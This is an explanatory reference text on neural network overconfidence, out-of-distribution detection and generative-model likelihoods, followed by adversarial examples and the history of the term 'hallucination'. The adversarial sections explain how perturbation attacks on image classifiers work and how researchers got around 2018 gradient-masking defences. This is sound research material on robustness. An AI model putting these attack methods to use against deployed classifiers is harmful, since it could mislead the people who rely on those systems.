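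Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling still helped on images, but much less than on undistorted ones. The temperature is fitted to familiar images and stays the same when blur makes the network wrong more often. On a different task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling worsened calibration when the researchers scrambled some of the input data, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. Temperature scaling is thus less effective against overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, although both fit the same definition.

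Ensembles did better because their confidence falls when their members disagree. If five networks give 95% to "cat" and 5% to "dog", and five others do the reverse, the average is 50% for each. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Doubling the width of a single network did not produce this benefit, so the ensemble's greater size alone probably doesn't explain it.

Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces overconfidence only if the networks disagree, and a deliberate search can find images on which they agree. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against three networks of different designs at once. For 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, they found images that received an average confidence of at least 90% for that label.

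Ovadia and colleagues also tried a more realistic problem, in which a classifier trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria received sequences from 60 other classes as well. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Modelling the inputs themselves

The classifiers in all these experiments learn only p(y|x). Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model that also learned p(x), the probability of the input itself, might be harder to fool, because a low p(x) would indicate that an image was unusual. They could not test this in 2014 because generative models did not yet work well on images as complex as ImageNet's.

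Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it four years later on smaller images. Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow, which converts images into random noise through exactly reversible steps. This lets researchers calculate the probability density of any image. Density is probability per unit of volume, used because a single point in a continuous space has zero probability. The team trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

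The model assigned higher density to the house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A typical house number therefore had a density about 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

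The same thing happened with two other types of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing, for instance, assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits. Averaging five models made almost no difference. The effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single uniform colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

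This result shows that unfamiliar images do not always have a low p(x), but it may not apply to every fooling image. A generative model may well give static low density, because static is highly irregular. The patterned images are more worrying because they are regular and repetitive, and these models tend to give regular images high density. The patterned images also fooled AlexNet most reliably.

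### Explanations for the high densities

The 2018 paper gives a statistical explanation. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. In one dimension, for example, if a model has learned a bell curve centred on 0, numbers that cluster tightly around 0 have a higher average density under the curve than the more widely spread numbers the model was trained on. The researchers derived the effect for a simplified version of Glow, using an approximation, and confirmed the resulting prediction that making images greyer, which reduces their variation, raises their density.

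In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued for checking whether an input's density is typical of the training data, rather than whether it is high. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, about 10^70 times likelier than any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have about 600 heads that nearly every real run is one of them. A run of 1,000 heads would be suspicious because its probability is too high. Their test therefore flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low, and it detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

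In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attributed the problem to the fact that simple images get high densities whatever the training data. They corrected each density with an estimate of the image's complexity, and the corrected score performed as well as or better than existing detectors.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model that assigns higher density to house numbers than to its training images never generates house numbers. The chance of generating an image from a region depends on the region's density multiplied by its volume. If one region has a thousand times the density of another but a billionth of its volume, it receives only a millionth as much probability. Simple images can vary in fewer independent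 ways, so they can occupy extremely thin regions. The paper's detector therefore accepts an image only if its density is high and the region around it extends in enough directions. To explain why real house numbers have high density at all, the researchers rely on earlier work, which found that flows mainly learn local relationships between pixels that many kinds of image share.

The preference for simple images is very general. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model, including a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. The rankings largely agreed with one another and with how far each image could be compressed as a JPEG. Even a Glow model trained on a single, very complex image ranked the test images in nearly the same order as one trained on the full dataset, so the training data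 alone is unlikely to explain the preference. A network called DINOv2 was the one clear exception, which the researchers attributed to the low resolution of the test images. They do not offer a final theory of the preference.

Researchers are still looking for remedies. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) disturbs images more strongly the less they resemble a stored set of familiar ones. This lowers the density the model assigns to unfamiliar images, so that familiar images receive the higher density, as expected.

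Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect model of p(x) cannot determine whether an input is unfamiliar, because that also depends on how likely the input would be under some other distribution. Suppose familiar values form a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones form an equally wide curve around 2. The value −3 is rarer than 2 among familiar data, but it is rarer still among unfamiliar data, so it almost certainly belongs to the familiar group. The value 2 is probably unfamiliar. A detector based on p(x) alone would wrongly rank −3 as the more unfamiliar of the two. In practice, designers seldom know the other distribution.

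### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often report the share of unfamiliar images a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, this rate is still high with the 2016 baseline. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average rate of 59.89% over four collections of unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 82.04%. Models trained to match images with text do better. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) reports a rate of 32.87% and an AUROC of 92.62% for one such model, CLIP, also averaged over four collections.

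Detection results depend heavily on how unfamiliar the images are. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on a highly accurate ImageNet classifier. Even with the best detector for each collection, the false acceptance rate ranged from 1.2% on a set of plant photographs to 65.0% on their own new collection. It contains 655 images that were in ImageNet's test data only because of labelling mistakes and belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that was originally labelled an electric ray. Many of the images closely resemble a listed class, so they are a harder test than most unfamiliar inputs.

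Li and colleagues argue that better detectors of the same type will not remove such errors. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels fits best, and it can be low even when none of them is correct. The network may also never have learned the features that distinguish a new kind of object from those in its training data. The researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to tell cats from dogs. They then tried to detect dogs by measuring how far the network's internal features for dog images lay from those for the training images. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance.

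Larger models learn more features, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained a separate detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no practical detector has. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, its AUROC on one difficult collection was more than five points short of perfect. Ensembles have a different limitation, which is that their members increasingly agree as the amount of familiar training data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

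Adding an "anything else" label has much the same weakness that Nguyen and colleagues encountered. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, because they resemble cups, but often failed on hamsters and mice. Training a network to be uncertain about a broad set of outside images improved detection of unfamiliar images in most of their tests, but reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on distorted images whose labels were still valid.

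With a model that matches images to text, a detector can use the names of unfamiliar objects instead of pictures of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model to list close relatives of each ImageNet class, and had the detector reject any image that matched those names better than the official ones. Together with names from a dictionary, this lowered the best false acceptance rate on their collection to 51.2%. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the rate for the same model fell to 6.0%. The model's features were therefore good enough to separate most of the images, but the detector had lacked the right names.

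## Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In one case, a network labelled an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon", although the photograph still showed a panda. The definition excludes fooling images, which have no correct answer to preserve.

### What counts as an adversarial example

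Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give a common definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example of the image x if

D(x, x′) is small, and c(x′) ≠ c*(x)

Here D measures the distance between images, c(x′) is the label the network gives the altered image, and c*(x) is the true label of the original. The definition leaves out the true label of the altered image, on the assumption that a small enough change cannot affect what the picture shows.

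Researchers therefore set a numerical limit on the change. The most common limit caps how much any single colour value can change. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the standard limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 of those steps, written 8/255. Another common limit caps the total change, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest stay the same. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular label. The difference matters on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack succeeds if the model mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman.

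Some researchers also use the term for changes that are visible but irrelevant. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes two: stickers that made a recognition system read a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses that made a face-recognition network identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. A blurred photograph that a network mislabels is not an adversarial example, because nobody chose the blur to cause the mistake.

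### The first experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that satisfied

f(x + r) = l

where f is the network's choice of label and every pixel of x + r stays within the permitted range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they used an approximate search. It succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, with changes that people could hardly see. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

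The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise almost twice as strong caused no errors.

The researchers also tested whether the altered images would fool other networks, a property now called transfer. They split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained a network of the same design on each. When images were altered to fool one network, the other misclassified 5.9% of them, against 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1 without altering their direction, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that strength. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98%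 of the enlarged examples. The weakness was therefore partly specific to one network and partly shared by networks trained separately.

This was puzzling, because the same networks did well on new images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They also used AlexNet's weights to calculate an upper limit on how much each layer could magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers multiply to about 800,000. A limit this large does not rule out adversarial examples, though it does not prove that they exist.

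### Many small changes adding up

One early guess was that deep networks are vulnerable because they compute such complicated, nonlinear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that the networks are too linear. Their argument starts from a classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If η is the change to the input x, and w is the list of weights, the new score is

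w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose no input value may move by more than ε. The attacker gets the largest rise in the score by moving each value up by ε where its weight is positive and down by ε where its weight is negative. Every term in w · η is then positive. With n input values and weights of average size m, the score rises by

ε × m × n

An ImageNet network typically receives 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The change to the panda image used ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. If the weights average 0.01 in size, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In the three-label example from the start of this reference, adding 10.5 to the gibbon's score of 2 would raise its probability from 11.7% to 99.98%.

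Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because about half the terms are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.01, randomly raising or lowering each pixel typically shifts the score by only about 0.03. Images are so vulnerable to adversarial changes because the combined effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, even though the largest permitted change to each pixel stays the same.

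Simple linear classifiers are vulnerable to this kind of attack. One that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong when attacked. For deep networks, the researchers treated the network as roughly linear near each image and moved every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raised the loss. This made a network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. They used a much larger ε of 0.25, but the digits are almost purely black and white and remain readable. A detector that flags low confidence would miss most errors like these.

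Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf's proof that confidence approaches 100% far from the training data also uses this linearity. Their proof moves the input a long way in almost any direction, while an adversarial example moves it a tiny distance in a carefully chosen one. Radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, do better on both problems, which is some evidence of a shared cause. Goodfellow and colleagues found these networks significantly less vulnerable to adversarial examples.

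Linearity probably does not fully explain adversarial examples. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within each of its regions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of them, more than a path in a random direction does. The score could still rise fairly steadily along the way, but a single set of weights does not describe the whole path.

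### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the network weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the most damage possible to each example:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, L is the loss and y is the correct label. In practice, the program attacks each training image using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly. The attack must be repeated throughout training because each adjustment changes which alterations increase the loss most.

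When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network this way on digits, its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size during training left the rate at 86% or higher, presumably because random noise almost never points in a damaging direction. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still high, at 81.4%.

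Temperature scaling cannot replace this training, because it leaves the network's answers unchanged, including the wrong ones it gives to adversarial examples.

Adversarial training also prepares a network only for the changes in S. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained on changes measured in one way has only limited resistance to changes measured in another.

### The defences of 2018

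Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and many researchers proposed defences that need less. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their method worked even against an attacker who knew the network's weights, but none offered a mathematical proof.

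Seven of the nine defences had the same flaw: they only made the gradient useless to attackers. Attacks usually follow this gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Some of the defences put the image through a step with no meaningful gradient, such as rounding its values. Others altered the image at random or processed it through so many repeated steps that the gradient vanished or exploded. Standard attacks then failed, but the adversarial examples still existed. Similarly, a classifier that reports only "airplane", without probabilities, gives an attacker less information but doesn't correct any of its mistakes.

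The researchers got around the flaw by estimating the missing gradients, for example by averaging over the random alterations or replacing the step that caused the problem with a smooth approximation. They stayed within each paper's limits on how much an input could be changed. Six defences failed, with accuracies between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, and the researchers counted it as partly broken.

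The two defences without the flaw were both forms of adversarial training. The one by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the standard limit on perturbation size. The attacks did not contradict their claims. The other defence kept 15% under a limit half as large.

These failures changed what counts as evidence for a defence. A single successful attack is enough to break a defence, so its designers have to show that no attack can succeed. Athalye and colleagues listed several signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. Another is that an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails.

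### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their view, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot see. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything that improves accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

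They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of [ y × f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst permitted change:

average of [ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a measure of ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.2. Its average then stays at least 0.8 in the right direction. A measure of a faint texture might average +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, but an attacker who can shift it by 2 can move its average to 1.5 in the wrong direction. Both features help classify unaltered photographs, so ordinary training teaches a classifier to use both.

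To test whether such patterns exist, the researchers slightly altered every training image in CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary network gave it a particular wrong label. They then replaced the image's original label with the wrong one. Every dog might now be labelled "frog", for instance, though it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

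The new network got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy was 63.3% in a second version, which assigned the wrong labels at random, and 95.3% after training on the original data. A network that had learned what people see in the pictures would have called real dogs frogs and scored close to zero, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs.

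The random version is weaker evidence because a small alteration can also shift a visible feature slightly toward the new label. In the first version, the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so they could not have helped.

This account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the patterns are in the photographs, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. The researchers trained networks of five designs on the relabelled images, and the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

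Their other main experiment has held up less well. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and found that ordinary training on the new images produced a fairly robust network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and measured only 2.0% accuracy under attack within the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation limit, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They concluded that the rebuilt images still contain fragile patterns.

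### Examples that are "just bugs"

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. He altered images so that one network would mislabel them but ten similar networks would not. The altered images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary adversarial examples, but otherwise behaved quite differently.

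| How the images were altered | Fooled a newly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The network in the bottom row learned to associate what people see in the pictures with the wrong labels, so it misclassified nearly every ordinary photograph. It learned nothing about real frogs from Nakkiran's alterations.

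He also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Yet when he trained an 18-layer ResNet until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data.

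Long training also made the 2017 networks overconfident, but by enlarging their scores. In Nakkiran's task, the network had to bend the boundaries between labels sharply around individual mislabelled images. One network could easily have both problems, and correcting the size of its scores would not change the bent boundaries.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from useful patterns. They argued that removing bugs will not be enough while useful but fragile patterns remain. Another critic, Eric Wallace, had objected that the relabelled images merely pass on what the first network had learned, since that network was used to alter them. The group accepted this description, but answered that a new network could only do better on real photographs if what it learned from the relabelled images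 also held for them.

Crawford and colleagues later tried to measure how common each kind is. They attacked one network and then showed the altered images to four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If the change barely affected the other four, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the first network. Under tight limits on the change, many successful attacks exploited such quirks, while under looser limits most altered patterns that all the networks used. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped or slightly rotated images designed to fool only the first network, it returned to the original label 86% of the time, compared with less than 5% for ordinary adversarial examples. They suspect that the two kinds lie on a continuum.

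### Other explanations

Another theory is that adversarial examples are a special case of unfamiliar inputs. According to this theory, real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and networks are reliable on this surface but have had no training just off it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that this cannot be the full explanation, because researchers have also found adversarial examples on the surface itself. The paper adds that there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

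Two papers connect adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Small changes to many unimportant features can then disturb an important one that shares their neurons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on toy models and an 18-layer ResNet that superposition is at least one of the causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary.

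*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that any classifier in high dimensions, even one that makes no errors on ordinary inputs, will have adversarial examples if each class is spread widely enough through the input space. Other proofs show that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough part of that space. Which condition better describes photographs is an open question.

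### Whether the network is mistaken

If a network calls the panda a gibbon because of a pattern that does occur in photographs of gibbons, it is less obvious what the network has done wrong. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, since people decide that ears count as evidence and faint textures do not. Buckner takes this view seriously and suggests that sensitivity to patterns people cannot perceive might help explain why networks do so well at tasks such as predicting how proteins fold.

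He also cites an experiment in which people looked at images made to fool networks, many of them meaningless, and guessed the networks' labels correctly more often than chance. One interpretation is that networks classify images by what they resemble, much as people would, but cannot distinguish this from what the images show.

Buckner argues that the patterns deep networks find could be artefacts, a third possibility besides real patterns and random noise. An artefact is a regular effect of the instrument on what it records. For example, the bright rings of lens flare in a photograph reliably indicate a strong light near the edge of the frame, although there were no rings in the scene. Flare is useful evidence to someone who knows how it arises, but it may mislead someone who doesn't. Buckner concludes that researchers need a theory of which artefacts deep networks produce before they can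 decide which of the networks' patterns to trust.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide some support for this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that the fragile patterns are useful to networks trained on labelled images but much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. If the patterns were part of what frogs look like, they should have helped in both cases.

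None of this makes "gibbon" the right answer, because the label is supposed to identify the animal in the photograph. But it helps explain the network's mistake, which is like that of a shopkeeper who checks banknotes only by their watermark. The rule is sensible for genuine notes and gives the right answer almost every time, until someone discovers it and forges the watermark.

### How robust image classifiers are now

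RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with the best undefended ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 75.28% of test images under attack and 93.6% of unaltered ones. The best undefended model correctly labels 99.5% of unaltered images.

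The table gives averages for the defended models. The limit on changes is 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it is 4/255.

| Test images | Defended models | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy, unaltered images | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 91.0% |

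The last two columns differ partly because defended models often use older designs. Where Bunzel could compare a defended model with an undefended one of exactly the same design, the defended model was on average less accurate by about 8 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts such a drop, because a network that has to ignore fragile patterns loses the information in them. Other explanations predict it too, such as that learning to resist attacks takes more data.

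Progress has been slow. Madry and colleagues' 47% dates from 2018, and the newest models in Bunzel's comparison are from 2024. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how much larger networks and more data would help. Their best network, trained largely on hundreds of millions of computer-generated images, reached 73.71% accuracy under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, so sources disagree about which network leads, but the top scores differ by only a point or two. Extrapolating from many smaller training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%. Reaching that with current methods would take roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 top-end chips.

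To measure human accuracy, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 altered images that their network had got wrong. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly. This is a rough estimate from a very small group. The images were designed to fool the network, so the result does not show how well people would do against attacks designed to fool people.

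The people's errors revealed a problem with the test. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the intended object, and some clearly showed a different one. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people labelling it. For those images, the small change had altered the right answer, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, even though the change stayed within the numerical limit. Without them, the network's accuracy under attack rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, a gap of about 17 points.

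## How "hallucination" came to mean invented content

Computer scientists used the word "hallucination" for decades before chatbots, and not always to mean an error. In *Why “Hallucination”?*, Pearson (2024) found two separate histories of the word, one in text processing and one in image processing.

The earliest use he quotes from text processing is in a 1982 report by John Tait, which criticized a text-parsing technique called FRUMP. The technique could match a passage to expected patterns regardless of what the passage said, which Tait called "the hallucination of matches". Tait also objected that the system gave no indication of having had difficulty, and thought it would probably be better for it to produce no analysis at all.

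### Detail added on purpose

In image processing, hallucination was the goal. Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis proposed a way to clean up pictures of fingerprints. In the first stage, which he called hallucination, a network turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns. He then modified the network so that a real, noisy print produced a similar but clean one.

Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, used the word for enlarging faces in surveillance pictures. Their program could enlarge a face from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, producing 64 pixels for each one the camera recorded. For every pixel of the large picture, the program searched a collection of sharp photographs for the face that best matched the small picture at that spot, comparing them at the same resolution. It copied how the brightness changed at that spot in the sharp photograph, then computed a large picture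 that fitted both the copied detail and the original pixels.

Trained on about 5,000 samples, many of them shifted copies of the same photographs, the method was more accurate than ordinary smooth enlargement for nearly all of 100 test faces. It was less accurate on other pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, presumably because the added detail still came from faces. Baker and Kanade pointed out that the process adds no new information, but they expected people shown the enlarged picture to be much more confident about whether they had seen the person before.

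### Invented links, translations and captions

In a 2015 blog post, Andrej Karpathy, later a founding member of OpenAI, used "hallucinated" to describe generated text. A network he had trained to imitate Wikipedia pages had produced a plausible web address that did not exist. Pearson shows that the term is more than thirty years older than this post, which several writers have taken for its origin. Nobody had asked the network for a working link, so the invented address was a successful imitation as well as a false reference.

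A translation is easier to judge because it can be checked against its source text. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) quotes a 2017 paper that described machine translations as often "quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input". Researchers came to call such translations hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) distinguishes hallucinations that appear when someone alters the source text, for instance by adding misspellings, from "natural" ones, which occur on unaltered text and are rare.

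For image captions, the source is the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted how often captioning programs named objects that were not there. They used two measures, both called CHAIR:

CHAIR_i = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with an absent object / all captions

One program produced the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a picture with no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is missing from the picture, so its CHAIR_i is 1/3, and it counts as one hallucinated caption in CHAIR_s. The researchers checked mentions of 80 kinds of object against both labelled outlines in the pictures and captions written by people, because people often leave objects out of their captions.

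On the standard test pictures, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an absent object, depending on the program. The usual quality scores did not reliably penalise this. On CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, the caption with the bench scored 0.87 and a correct caption without it scored 0.54. Training the programs directly to raise their CIDEr score increased hallucination in three of the five designs that Rohrbach and colleagues compared. In one, the share of captions naming an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

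They suspected two main causes. A program might misclassify something in the picture, as image classifiers ordinarily do, or it might name an object because the word often follows the words before it. To separate the two, they trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict each word from the preceding words alone. For a plate of food, the captioning program wrote "broccoli and a fork". The picture model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, but no fork, whereas "fork" was the language model's top prediction. Programs that hallucinated more tended to make this second kind of error. "Object hallucination" therefore covered both ordinary classification errors and errors that arise from producing text.

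### Two articles in Wired

On 9 March 2018, Wired published an article by Tom Simonite about adversarial examples, "AI has a hallucination problem that's proving tough to fix". According to the article, as quoted in Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018), subtle changes to images, text or audio could fool AI systems into "perceiving things that aren't there". Bio-IT World's *AI Has a Hallucination Problem Thats Proving Tough to Fix* (2018), a notice published the same day, adds that defences proposed by Google, Amazon and others were also vulnerable.

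The linguist Mark Liberman replied on Language Log within a day, pointing out that Google's translation program produced "spectacular hallucinations" without any attacker. Random strings of vowels, the Vietnamese alphabet or random typing on a Thai keyboard could trigger them. He explained that such input lies far outside the training set, and that the program often returns something fairly sensible instead of recognising the input as nonsense. He added in the comments that a person would say something like "Excuse me, what did you say?"

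A few days later a reader added that the program could also get ordinary sentences wrong. It had translated a Hungarian sentence about vizslas, a breed of dog, as "Aquariums are aristocrats of the dog world." Within a week, the article and the replies to it had used "hallucination" for adversarial examples, failures on unfamiliar input and a plain mistranslation.

The following year, Louise Matsakis reported in Wired on MIT research into adversarial examples. She now wrote that algorithms fooled by them are "not hallucinating" but seeing something that people don't, according to the excerpt on MIT News. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' argument that networks respond to faint patterns that really are in the photographs. If hallucinating means perceiving something absent, a network that responds to such a pattern is not hallucinating.

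Writers therefore used "hallucination" for adversarial examples before most people had heard it used for chatbots. The shared term does not show that the two errors are related. Finding out whether they are requires examining the errors themselves.

### Definitions after ChatGPT

Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their search of 14 databases, which ended in October 2023, found 333 records with a definition. There was no agreed definition, and some contradicted each other. Four ideas recur in current work.

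One sense of "hallucination" is unfaithfulness to a source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent information in the document, while extrinsic ones add information that isn't in it. Summaries that called someone "former London mayor" or "former London mayoral candidate" were intrinsic hallucinations because they used the article's own terms but distorted what it said. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) applies the same distinction to objects mentioned in image captions. A hallucinated object is intrinsic if it is definitely not in the picture and extrinsic if the picture can neither confirm nor rule it out.

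Many chatbot questions come without a source document, and researchers increasingly checked answers against facts about the world instead. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how they broadened "source" to include general knowledge, until "hallucination" covered any false output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the prompt or supplied text, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with what is known about the world.

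These names do not correspond exactly to the older pair. A summary that adds a correct date missing from the article contains an extrinsic hallucination but not a factual error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes such overlapping schemes as a sign that researchers are still settling on terms.

Hallucination can also be defined relative to the training data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as hallucinated if the training data do not support it, even if the claim is true. This suits the paper, which measures how well models learn new facts under a training method that protects privacy. A true statement can be a hallucination relative to the fine-tuning data but not relative to the original training text.

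Other definitions also require confidence. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* reserves the word for "confident yet unfounded generation". *LAAF* leaves confidence out and defines a hallucination as fluent output unsupported by the input, the retrieved documents or the world.

### Four test cases

Small examples show how far these definitions differ:

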